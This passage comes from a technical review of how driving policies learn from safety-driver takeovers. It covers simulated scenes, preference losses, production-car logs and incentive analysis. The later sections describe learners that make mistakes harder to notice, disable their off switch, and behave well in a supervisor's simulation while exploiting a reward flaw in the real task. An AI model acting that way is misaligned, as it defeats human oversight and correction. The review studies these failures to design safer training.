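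DRARL would probably discard a takeover made because the policy braked too gently behind a van. Vans brake often, so the van's behaviour is familiar, and DRARL would miss the policy's mistake. *ThriftyDAgger* raised the same objection to measures of unfamiliarity.

Wang and Zhou compared automated driving with simulated human driving, a method that could detect this case. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the automated approach. Takeovers were more likely when the real car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated human would have been. This suggests that in many takeovers behind another vehicle, drivers are reacting to something the automation does differently from a person. They might still be reacting to discomfort rather than danger.

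### Many scenes from one takeover

Once DRARL has found the reason for a takeover, it builds a simulated scene around that reason. It switches the cyclist from the recording to a traffic model at one of two points chosen at random. Replaying the whole recording would train the policy on one exact sequence of events, with a cyclist who never reacts to the car.

In some episodes, the simulation switches from the recording to the traffic model just before the cyclist speeds up, so the cyclist may well yield. In others, it switches only after the unexpected acceleration. The policy thus encounters both the dangerous cyclist and a harmless one who looks the same at first.

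Training in these scenes rewards speed and progress and penalises collisions. Takeovers affect only which scenes are used for training, so the policy gets no reward for avoiding a takeover itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested DRARL on two types of case, a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across a junction and a car cutting in. They trained on about 5% of the 100 rebuilt cases of each type. The tests included harmless variants, such as a pedestrian who speeds up only slightly, to check for excessive caution.

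| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | 45% | 55% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| DRARL with a random starting point | 12% | 49% | 39% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 18% | 6% | 81% | 13% |

The policy trained from random starting points often learned to be needlessly cautious. It avoided most collisions at the crossing but got stuck in 39% of the tests. Finding the right moment made the policy safer and less hesitant, although it still got stuck in 18%.

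Starting the simulated scene at the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had already happened. Starting earlier helped, but the earliest starting point did not work best.

### Takeovers that express taste

Some drivers take over even when the software is working as its designers intended. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked 17 people to commute for a week in Porsche cars with a production system that controls speed but not steering. After each intervention, the drivers recorded the reason aloud. Interventions included changing the set speed and using the pedals.

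The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, an average of once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 54% of interventions reflected a personal preference. Another 28% dealt with traffic situations the system was not built for, such as red lights, and 12% corrected faulty sensor or map data.

The most common preference was for a different speed on straight roads, and in about 85% of those cases the driver exceeded the speed limit. A learner that avoided these takeovers would therefore break the law, and it might also become more dangerous while its takeover rate improved.

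Training a policy on all the drivers' interventions would not produce an average style either, because six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the interventions to slow down later before a lower speed limit. The policy would learn this habit mostly from those six, while most of the others seemed satisfied with the original behaviour.

The same group then built a system that learns each driver's preferences. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested it in a moving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The route was 4.5 kilometres of curvy rural road, and the ordinary system could handle every situation on it, so nobody had to intervene for safety. People still had an intervention active for 55% of the time they drove with the ordinary system.

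The adaptive system stores a speed for each point on the route. On the assumption that drivers react late and too strongly, it extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. If a driver presses the accelerator from metre 100 to metre 140, the adjustment begins at metre 80. The system then averages the driver's speed with its own and smooths the result. For a driver who wanted 90 km/h where the stored speed was 70, the new speed is about 80 km/h. The driver can intervene again on the next lap to raise it further. The system applies changes to the set speed in full, without averaging.

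Each participant drove with the ordinary system first and the adaptive one second. Satisfaction with the speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 preferred the adaptive system's speeds. The share of time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%. Part of this drop follows from the design, because the adaptive system stored earlier changes to the set speed, while drivers had to repeat them with the ordinary one. The fixed order may also have helped the adaptive system, since people knew the road better by then.

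Schwager and colleagues measured satisfaction and interventions, not safety. Their system also learned from accidental interventions, which the affected drivers found difficult and irritating to undo. The researchers propose filtering out accidental interventions and learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place.

### Do inexperienced supervisors step in too early?

A supervisor's experience may matter as much as taste. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The study did not involve driving. Everyone saw the same recording of each tunnel until they stepped in. They could do this once, by giving the robot a new waypoint.

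The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators. Novices tended to react to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, whereas experienced operators gave it time to free itself. In simulations of what happened next, the robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. Yet the novices were about as confident as the experienced operators, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10.

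The differences are less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the analysis treated each person's four attempts as if they came from four different people. Waiting was also less risky in this task than it is on the road. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses time, while a car that fails to recover may crash, so experienced safety drivers may not wait as long. If new drivers do step in early, however, a method that penalises every takeover will teach the policy to avoid situations it could have handled.

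### One recording, several possible causes

Suppose a safety driver takes over and brakes hard 25 metres behind a van. If the driver was distracted and should have acted sooner, a policy that copies the braking learns to brake too late. If the driver was nervous and the policy was about to brake anyway, penalizing the policy for the takeover teaches it needless caution. If the driver likes a long gap, the policy learns that driver's personal preference.

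The remedies for late takeovers and unnecessary ones conflict. Extending the pre-takeover window further back captures more of the mistake when the takeover is late, but it labels more good driving as bad if the takeover was unnecessary. Some methods for production-car logs shift the correction itself to an earlier time, which carries the same risk. Discarding doubtful takeovers keeps the policy from learning needless caution, but could remove the only recording of a rare and dangerous mistake.

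The most direct way to tell the cases apart is to ask the driver. In Schwager and colleagues' road study, only about 3% of the commuters' interventions had no known reason, and LfDI requires only a number from one to four from the driver. A company can require its safety drivers to give this feedback, but owners of production cars probably won't do so for every takeover.

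## Learning from takeover logs of production cars

A production car can save a recording of every takeover automatically, so a carmaker with a large fleet can collect thousands without asking drivers anything. Its engineers then have to judge from the recordings alone which takeovers came late and which were unnecessary. They use the takeovers for post-training, a further stage of training for a policy that already drives fairly well after copying human driving.

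Takeover logs are hard to get outside the industry, so two research projects tried the idea in the CARLA simulator, with a program in place of the driver.

### Copy the takeover, then prefer it

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact positions and speeds of all road users from the simulator. While the learned policy drives from camera images, PDM-Lite computes its own commands in the background. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the policy's.

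Training uses each takeover twice. The first stage copies the program's driving, as in DAgger. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Here the better output is the expert's action a_e, and the worse one is a_n, the action that the policy currently considers most likely. The loss is

−log σ(β log π(a_e|s) − β log π(a_n|s) − μ) + log σ(−μ)

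with β and μ both set to 0.1. Suppose the policy gives its favourite path a probability of 60% and the expert's path 10%. The loss is then about 0.1. It falls to zero once the expert's path is as likely as the policy's favourite, so training stops pushing at that point. Predictive Preference Learning, which also compares the two actions, has no such stopping point.

Liu and colleagues argue that both stages are needed, because copying makes the expert's action more likely but does little to suppress the mistake, and preference training works poorly on a policy that hasn't learned how to recover. They tested this on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA, where a drive succeeds if the car finishes in time without a violation. After one round, success rose from 25.4% to 29.8% with copying alone, 33.2% with preferences alone and 34.9% with both. Further rounds, each with about 5,800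 to 6,400 new samples, raised it to 40.8%, with no gain after the fourth round. PDM-Lite itself succeeds on 83.5% of the routes.

The car also tended to stay stopped, a common fault in cloned policies. Liu and colleagues added a rule that applies the throttle for a second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before post-training, this rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 28.8% to 14.3%, but the car also committed more violations. The finished policy still needed the rule, especially at traffic lights, because the model detects the lights but not their colour. Neither takeover trigger was designed to catch needless waiting, so the recordings probably contained few examples of setting off again.

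### Correcting the words before the takeover

TakeVLA, the method in *Learning from Mistakes*, comes from several of the same researchers. It adds a trigger for cars that get stuck in dense traffic and also trains on the second before each takeover.

Nobody knows what the expert would have done in that second, because the policy was still driving. TakeVLA gets around this with SimLingo, a model that writes a short sentence about what to do next and then plans a path that depends on the sentence. The software can correct the sentence without knowing the right path. If a looming collision triggered the takeover, the label for the preceding second becomes an urgent instruction to stop. The loss is

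L = L_words + (1 − m) L_driving

where m is 1 before the takeover and 0 otherwise. Behind the van, the policy learns to write "stop now" a second earlier than the program stepped in. Since it has already learned to drive in line with its own sentences, it should brake earlier too.

A further stage, Scenario Dreaming, adds reinforcement learning. The software rebuilds the two seconds after a recorded moment as a simple map of moving rectangles, in which all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The policy produces eight responses, and a model of the car's motion calculates where each would take the car. At each step, the reward falls by the car's distance from the expert's path, and by another 30 points if the car overlaps another vehicle. Training then makes the responses with above-average total rewards more likely.

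These are the results after one round:

| Training | Driving score | Success | Average time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo before post-training | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.2 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| And more urgent wording | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| And labels before the takeover | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| And Scenario Dreaming | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

The driving score is the share of the route completed, minus a deduction for violations. Labeling the moments before the takeover hardly changed the success rate but lengthened the average time-to-collision by almost half a second. Copying takeovers seems to have taught the policy to complete more routes, while the earlier labels seem to have taught it to stay further from hazards.

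After three rounds, success reached 73.7%, and the average time-to-collision was 0.85 seconds longer than SimLingo's. The final policy drove as fast relative to surrounding traffic as SimLingo did, so slower driving doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers removed the explicit collision penalty and rewarded only closeness to the expert's path, the time-to-collision after one round fell to 7.54 seconds, below its value without any Scenario Dreaming.

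TakeVLA also depended less than SimLingo on a rule for getting a stationary car moving. Without the rule, TakeVLA succeeded on 68.2% of routes and ran out of time on 9.2%, compared with 55.5% and 12.4% for SimLingo. The takeovers triggered when a car got stuck probably helped, though the researchers did not test that trigger separately.

Results were best when takeovers and the seconds before them made up 20% of the training samples, and worst when they made up all of them. The 20% share may not suit other methods, since Zhong and colleagues trained a close relative of SimLingo on 70% new samples and 30% old ones.

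PDM-Lite is convenient as a safety driver because it applies the same triggers every time, without distraction or a preference for speeding. Neither project therefore had to deal with the late and unnecessary takeovers that are common in real logs.

### 11,162 takeovers from three cities

Ren and colleagues did have to deal with them. Their policy runs on the onboard computers of production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers supervise it. It receives images from seven cameras and measurements from lidar. Ten times a second, it generates 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and gives each a confidence score. The car follows the highest-scoring path until the next plan replaces it.

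The car saves a recording from 30 seconds before each takeover to 30 seconds after it. Ren and colleagues dropped recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, which left 11,162 takeovers and about four million frames.

Navigation accounts for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Braking, traffic lights and everything else make up the remaining 8.4%. In one navigation case, the car failed to make a right turn on its route. Many of these takeovers probably had little to do with danger, but they stop the policy from avoiding takeovers by skipping turns, a weakness of Wayve's reward for distance.

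In ordinary cloning, the target at each moment is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Two seconds before a takeover, that path consists of two seconds of the policy's driving followed by four seconds of the driver's. Behind the van, the target would be to brake gently for two seconds and then hard, so a policy that copied it perfectly would reproduce the late reaction.

HG-DAgger avoids this by leaving out everything before the takeover, but then has no examples of prevention. Ren and colleagues keep the seconds before the takeover and look for a better target than the recorded path.

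### Moving the correction forward in time

One source of better targets is the driver's own correction, started earlier. If p(t) is the car's recorded position t seconds from now, the software builds five new paths,

p(t + Δ) − p(Δ), with Δ = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds

It cuts off the first Δ seconds and shifts the rest back to start at the car's current position. With Δ = 1.5, hard braking that would have begun in two seconds begins in half a second.

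The start of the shifted path may not match the car's current speed or heading. The software rejects a path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its initial heading differs by more than 30 degrees. These limits are generous enough that the software could accept a path starting at 32 km/h for a car travelling at 50 km/h, although no car can slow down that much instantly. Ren and colleagues treat the paths as proposals to be scored and do not require them to be physically exact.

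At 50 km/h, shifting a correction by 1.5 seconds moves it 21 metres along the road. Braking that much earlier behind a van is usually harmless, but turning that much earlier can put the car on the pavement. The shifted paths worked well in two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate: the missed right turn and a street cleaner stepping into the car's way. In the other two, a right turn at night with oncoming traffic and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

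The software therefore also adds candidates based on the policy's own 32 plans. It includes each plan along with three variants, made by randomly stretching or shrinking the plan both forwards and sideways. For example, shrinking a 60-metre plan to 42 metres gives a slower drive along much the same route. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, each frame has 134 candidates.

### A scorer that marks down what led to the takeover

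A separate neural network then scores the candidates. It learns from two losses. A matching loss, which applies to every frame, teaches it to give the highest score to whichever candidate lies closest to the path actually driven. That is reasonable for undisturbed driving and for the driver's own driving after the takeover. In the six seconds before a takeover the matching loss has only a tenth of its normal weight, and the software adds a preference loss:

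log(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path, and s_alt is an average of the alternatives' scores, weighted towards the higher ones. When s_alt is 1, the loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 2 and 0.13 if it scores −1.

The preference loss pushes the recorded path below the alternatives without identifying which of them is right. Liu and colleagues' pairs do identify a better action, because an expert was there to show one just after their policy proposed the worse one. A six-second plan is harder to judge because the car replaces it after a tenth of a second, so nobody sees how it would have ended.

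The scorer has to learn which paths are better from the matching loss, and therefore from what drivers and the uninterrupted policy did in similar scenes. Neither loss measures collisions or distances to other road users. The scorer can learn to favour braking early for a pedestrian only because such braking appears in the corrections or in the recorded uninterrupted driving.

Ren and colleagues tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of human driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the one the human drove, compared with 5 metres for a random choice and 0.33 metres for the best available candidate. A scorer trained only on matching averaged 1.75 metres, so the preference loss helped even on ordinary driving. But the scorer found the best candidate in only 12% of frames, and the test did not measure how well it judges the moments before a takeover.

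### Replacing a third of the targets

The software replaces a training target only if the frame falls in the six seconds before a takeover and some candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. This happened in 34% of the frames in that window. The policy then trains on the revised targets. In each frame, training moves the closest of the policy's 32 plans nearer to the target and raises that plan's confidence score. Training changes only the two parts of the network that generate and select plans. The scorer never runs in the car.

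The threshold is also the main protection against learning from unnecessary takeovers. If a driver took over just to go faster, the scorer may find no candidate clearly better than the policy's own driving, and the target stays the same. This protection is incomplete because the preference loss penalizes the driving before every takeover, whether or not the policy was at fault. The software also doesn't change the driving recorded after the takeover, so a driver who sped up to 20 km/h above the limit still provides examples of speeding. Zhou and colleagues would try to discard such a takeover.

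A six-second window may also be too short for the most common kind of takeover. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. If it misses a right turn because it did not change lanes 200 metres before the junction, the mistake falls outside the window, and the policy still learns to copy it as normal driving.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues did not drive the new policy on the road. They rebuilt 596 scenes from takeovers that they had kept out of training, using 4D Gaussian splatting, a technique that turns recordings into a moving three-dimensional scene. As the policy steers, the simulator draws what the cameras and lidar would record from the car's new position. Hardware problems ruled out a few runs, which left 587 scenes for the main comparison:

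| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed policy | Direct imitation | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

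Training on the revised targets cut the number of failed scenes from 171 to 108. Direct imitation cut it to 145, so even unedited takeovers were useful overall. But direct imitation failed in five more cut-in scenes than the original policy. Copied delays should hurt most in cut-ins, which leave little time to react. Direct imitation also failed in one more obstacle scene, a difference too small to interpret. Obstacle scenes remained hard for every method, and the policy trained on the revised targets still failed in almost half of them.

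In one scene, a pedestrian steps into the car's path. The deployed policy brakes at up to 2.5 metres per second squared and hits the pedestrian. The retrained policy brakes earlier and harder, at up to 3.8, slows almost to a standstill and then drives on. The policy in our van example needs the same correction.

Success in this test mainly means not hitting anything. Ren and colleagues list checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, and for valid output, but none for progress or for following the route. The results therefore don't show whether the policy now makes the turns it used to miss, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover. A car that stopped early and stayed there could pass some of the scenes, though the pedestrian example shows that the retrained policy doesn't always do this.

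The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does. If the new policy brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down, and the collision counts against the policy. But an oncoming driver who gave way in the recording will give way again, even if the car now turns more aggressively.

### Which steps mattered

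Both the shifted corrections and the random variants of the plans seem necessary. With all five shifted corrections and the 32 original plans but no random variants, success was 73.2%, slightly below direct imitation. With three variants of each plan it was 81.5%, and with five variants it was 78.6%. Success also rose with the number of shifts, from 75.3% with one to 75.9% with three and 81.5% with five, though this uneven rise may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

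Training the scorer on matching alone gave 77.2%. Using pairs that treat the recorded takeover as the better example, much as Liu and colleagues do, gave 76.3%, as one would expect if many recorded takeovers are not good examples. Replacing a target whenever any candidate scored higher, with no threshold and no six-second limit, gave 79.4%. That version did worse than the full method and replaced more than twice as many of the targets before takeovers (78%).

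Ren and colleagues also trained the policy to maximise the score directly, which reached 77.3%, about four points below the full method. They suggest that the policy began to produce plans unlike those the scorer had learned from, so the scores became less reliable. A policy trained to maximise scores will also tend to find plans that the scorer overrates. Choosing from a fixed list of candidates limits this effect.

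### The driver guards and the learning happens elsewhere

Wayve's car tried out new actions on the road, and the safety driver had to step in when they went wrong. Production cars don't experiment in this way. They follow the best plan they have, and the driver takes over when that plan is not good enough. New actions are tried afterwards on a server, where a path that runs into a pedestrian injures no one. Such a path gets a low score, provided the scorer detects the collision.

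A fleet also makes the rarity of takeovers less of a problem. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of safety evidence for European regulators, reports that owners have driven more than 10.5 billion km with the company's supervised self-driving system. At one takeover per 10,000 km, that would amount to about a million takeovers.

When a policy learns offline, nobody finds out how drivers respond to its new behaviour until the update reaches the road. A policy that brakes earlier gets into different situations from its predecessor, and the old logs don't cover them. TakeAD and TakeVLA collected new takeovers from each version of the policy. Ren and colleagues report a single update, and write that such updates could reach production cars over the air.

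Road tests of related methods are still short. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* uses fleet logs to generate dangerous traffic situations for post-training. Applied to the driving system of a production car, the AITO M9, it reduced collisions in simulation by up to 45.5%, and the car then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a takeover. That distance is too short to establish much, because even a policy that needed a takeover every 67 km on average would have about a 5% chance of covering it without one. *EponaX* (2026) describes a similar test of another driving model over about 240 km on four loops in Shanghai. The team recorded what prompted each takeover, which is more informative than a count of takeovers alone, and found that the car followed navigation guidance in about 98% of cases.

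### What companies say about their own training

Several companies say they train on data from their fleets, but they rarely say what part takeovers play. GM announced in April 2026 that more than 200 development vehicles would gradually enter public traffic, each with a test driver ready to take control. GM says data from these drives will go back into development and improve the driving model. Rivian describes a system in which its cars send tagged events to the company's cloud, where software sorts and labels them to train its driving model. Tesla says its network learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving.

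None of these descriptions mentions takeovers as training data. Some companies may well use them anyway, since a takeover is such an obvious event to tag.

The American company comma.ai makes openpilot, software that adds driver assistance to existing cars. In *Autonomy*, a 2024 post, its head of autonomy Harald Schäfer wrote that openpilot would eventually run reinforcement learning on the device in the car and learn from disengagements. For the version released in 2026, comma instead began by training a large network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video to predict what the cameras will record after a given action, according to *openpilot 0.11*. It then trained the driving policy entirely within those predictions, to copy the actions that the large network suggested.

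## Avoiding takeovers and avoiding danger: what the cases show together

If the takeover rate falls after a carmaker updates its fleet, the new policy may be getting into danger less often, or drivers may be stepping in less often when it does. Most of the training methods could produce either result. The table lists what each reward or loss favours and an undesired behaviour that would score just as well.

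| Method | What scores best | Undesired behaviour that also scores well | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve's 2018 reward | Covering ground without a takeover | Avoiding difficult turns | Argued; the test road had no turns to avoid |
| HG-DAgger | Matching the driver's corrections | Causing the same emergency every time and recovering well | Argued from a two-state example |
| EIL | Driving that nobody interrupts | Taking risks that the driver stops too late or not at all | Observed on a simulated motorway by Zhu and colleagues |
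| HACO without a takeover cost | Reaching places where corrections raised the estimated value | Driving to the road's edge | Observed once, and in all five runs of a similar test with EGPO |
| HACO with a flat takeover cost | Few takeovers | Never setting off | Observed once |
| RLIF | No takeovers | Avoiding the task, for example by parking | Observed with a simulated lander; never tested with a car |
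| Proxy Value Propagation | Acting as the driver did in corrections | Returning to places with many corrections | Never tested separately |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Choosing the driver's action over the policy's own | Standing still, if the driver only prevents crashes | Never tested |
| Post-training on production-car logs | Planning paths close to the revised targets | Speeding, as some drivers do after taking over | Never tested |

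Nobody has observed a real car parking to avoid takeovers or heading for the edge of the road to provoke them. But the tests on real cars were too short or too simple to rule either out. A policy might also make mistakes that the driver doesn't notice. Those mistakes wouldn't appear in a log of takeovers, and only the motorway experiment comes close to testing for them.

### Hazards, attention and unnecessary takeovers

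Let H be the number of hazards per 1,000 km, meaning situations in which the policy's driving needs a correction to stay safe. Let p be the chance that the driver notices a hazard and takes over, and U the number of unnecessary takeovers. Then

expected takeovers = H × p + U

expected missed hazards = H × (1 − p)

Here are two invented policies:

| Per 1,000 km | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
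| Hazards | 6 | 8 |
| Share that the driver notices | 90% | 25% |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 2 | 2 |
| Expected takeovers | 7.4 | 4 |
| Missed hazards | 0.6 | 6 |

Penalizing a learner for each takeover favors policy B, which has more hazards than policy A and leaves ten times as many uncorrected. Policy A might brake late and hard, which anyone in the car can feel, while policy B might follow other cars slightly too closely at a steady speed, which feels calm.

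Training could produce B without anything like an intention to deceive. The first formula multiplies H by p, so making mistakes 10% harder to notice lowers the penalty as much as making 10% fewer of them. In Zhu and colleagues' model of a driver who adds up recent errors, a policy never triggers a takeover if that total stays just below the driver's threshold.

A collision penalty corrects this preference only if it is large enough. Suppose one missed hazard in ten ends in a collision. Wu and colleagues' simulated car lost 10 points for each takeover or collision. With these penalties, A loses about 75 points per 1,000 km and B loses 46, so B still scores better. The collision penalty would have to be more than 6.3 times the takeover penalty for A to score better.

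The takeover rate can also fall when the policy doesn't change. If the driver of policy A comes to trust it and notices only 45% of hazards, takeovers drop from 7.4 to 4.7 while missed hazards rise from 0.6 to 3.3. If that trust also halves the unnecessary takeovers, the total drops to 3.7, half the original rate. Public disengagement counts have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues quote a US average of 47,000 km per disengagement as a milestone, but that figure alone doesn't separate the cars' progress from the drivers' habits.

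### Where fewer takeovers did go with fewer crashes

If p and U stay constant, every hazard the policy learns to avoid lowers both the takeover rate and the number of missed hazards. Several experiments nearly met this condition, usually because a program supervised the learner or a person watched closely for less than an hour.

The clearest case is Wang and colleagues' drone, which learned from both takeover penalties and corrections and then never collided when it flew alone. When students supervised Predictive Preference Learning, takeovers and crashes fell together during training.

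Luo and colleagues tracked takeovers while RLIF learned to rotate a pen in a simulated robot hand. The supervisor judged the learner's actions by their value, and its takeovers became rarer as the success rate rose. The supervisor did not become more lenient over time, so growing trust cannot explain the decline.

HACO's takeover rate and takeover cost per drive also fell during training. Li and colleagues interpret the falling cost as a sign that the policy's proposals were getting closer to the human's actions. That would be useful evidence, because a bored supervisor can lower the takeover rate without the proposals getting any better. But the total cost per drive also falls when there are fewer takeovers, so the average cost per takeover would be more convincing.

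The comparison between HACO and Proxy Value Propagation is less clear. The method that needed less human driving also crashed less during training. But when the human had used a steering wheel in training, that method crashed slightly more often than the other in tests without a human.

Takeovers therefore seem to be a good guide to danger when the supervisor is attentive and applies the same standard throughout. The supervisors in these cases also had short shifts and frequent hazards, unlike someone who watches a nearly finished policy for months.

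### Nobody sees what would have happened

When the safety driver brakes behind the van and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one, or the policy may have been about to brake anyway. The recording would be the same either way, because the takeover replaced the events that would have distinguished the two. A crash would settle the question, but the driver is there to prevent crashes, so the better the driver does that job, the harder it is to find out which takeovers were necessary.

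This is also why Peng and colleagues could not give the policy's rejected action an ordinary reward. Finding out where that action led could mean repeating a dangerous mistake on a real road.

In a simulator, researchers can at least change the timing of a takeover. Zhong and colleagues did so in CARLA for takeovers where their software had found a path out of danger. When the expert program took over at its usual moment, in 11.1% of cases the car still hit the road user that had triggered the takeover. When the program waited another 0.3 seconds, this rose to 28.0%. So about one takeover in six prevented a collision that the delay would have allowed. Taking over earlier than usual brought no clear improvement. The figures count only collisions during the delay or within two seconds after the takeover.

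Ren and colleagues' reconstructed scenes give a rough indication of what would have happened without real takeovers. When the deployed policy was left in control, it avoided a collision in about seven of ten situations where someone had taken over.

Some of those seven in ten takeovers may still have been necessary, since a near miss or a missed turn also passes the test. The replayed traffic may also include reactions to what the human driver did. Still, the result suggests that many takeovers do not prevent a collision, and a method that penalises all takeovers equally will discourage much driving that would not have ended in a collision.

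### Learners that a human overrides

Theorists have also studied the related problem of how to let a human interrupt a learner without distorting what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside. Similarly, a car may learn to avoid right turns because they often end in a takeover.

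Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's policy instead of an event in its environment. The policy that the robot actually follows is

θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π

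where π is the learner's own policy, π_INT is the behaviour that replaces it, and I(s) indicates how strongly state s calls for an interruption. The factor θ is the chance that a requested interruption takes effect.

θ has to start below one and only gradually approach it. Otherwise the learner might never find out where its own actions lead in the states where humans interrupt. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption fails with probability 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A car on this schedule would sometimes ignore the driver's hands on the wheel just when the driver thought a takeover was necessary. The guarantee depends on occasionally letting the unseen outcome happen, which nobody could accept on a public road.

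The theory also assumes that the designer has written a correct reward, so the learner loses nothing by ignoring interruptions. In RLIF, takeovers are the only source of reward, so a learner that ignored them would have nothing to learn from.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the learner's choice. They add one function to the usual description of a decision problem:

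P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the learner's policy is π. For a supervised car, it describes which actions the driver overrides and what the driver does instead.

Whether a learner adapts to this function depends mainly on how it estimates future reward. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both add the current reward to the estimated value of the next step, but they make different assumptions about the next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa. They also tested evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep the ones that collect the most reward.

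| Algorithm | Next action assumed | Response to overrides | Disabled its off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignores them | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One that the learner's own policy would choose | Ignores them | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out, including any override | Steers away from states where overrides reduce its reward | Yes |
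| Evolution strategies | None; only total reward counts | Also changes its current action to avoid an override | Yes |

The last column comes from a small grid world in which a supervisor could stop the learner unless the learner first disabled its off switch. Ignoring overrides was safer there, but not in a second grid world, where drinking whisky earned a small reward and made later moves partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they also ignored this change to their actions, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

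In a third experiment, a supervisor first ran the learner's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's result, even though it received less reward, because the supervisor could see that something was wrong with the reward.

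For a safety driver, this is the difference between policies A and B. An algorithm that adapts fully to its supervisor can gain by making its mistakes harder to notice. One that ignores overrides doesn't gain from this, but if the reward favours an action the driver rejects, it will keep proposing that action.

Without a takeover cost, HACO's car drove to the edge of the road. It did not ignore overrides, even though its critic assumes, as in Virtual Sarsa, that the next action comes from the learner's own policy. The proofs do not cover this case because they concern a learner that has a fixed task reward and keeps trying every action in every state. HACO has no task reward, and a good driver stops the learner from taking the actions whose consequences it has not yet seen.

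### Who gets credit for the rescue?

Even Q-learning adapts to overrides if the software records the action the policy proposed instead of the one the car took. Suppose a half-trained policy has let the car drift to the edge of its lane. The policy can continue straight, or it can steer back clumsily and lose some time. Leaving the road would incur a 50-point penalty, but if the policy continues straight, the driver takes over and steers back smoothly.

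| Policy's proposal | What the car does | Points for the rest of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | The driver steers back smoothly | 10 |
| Clumsy steering | The policy steers back clumsily | 8 |

If the software credits the executed action, smooth steering gets 10 points and clumsy steering gets 8. The policy learns to steer back smoothly and can still do so when the driver is gone.

If the software credits the policy's proposed action, going straight gets the 10 points that the driver earned. This is more than the 8 points for the policy's own steering, so the policy learns to go straight and leaves the road the first time no driver takes over.

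A less reliable driver would change the second result. If the driver misses one drift in ten, going straight on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, and the policy learns to steer for itself. With these numbers, it learns to rely on the driver only if the driver catches more than about 97% of drifts. A penalty of more than 2 points per takeover also teaches the policy to steer for itself, but without letting the car leave the road, which is why such penalties help against policies that rely on the driver to rescue them.

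Crediting the executed action has its own gap. If the driver catches every drift, the car never continues straight from the edge, so the recordings contain no evidence of the value of doing so. A table of values would leave that action at its starting value, while a neural network would estimate its value from similar situations, and the estimate may be wrong.

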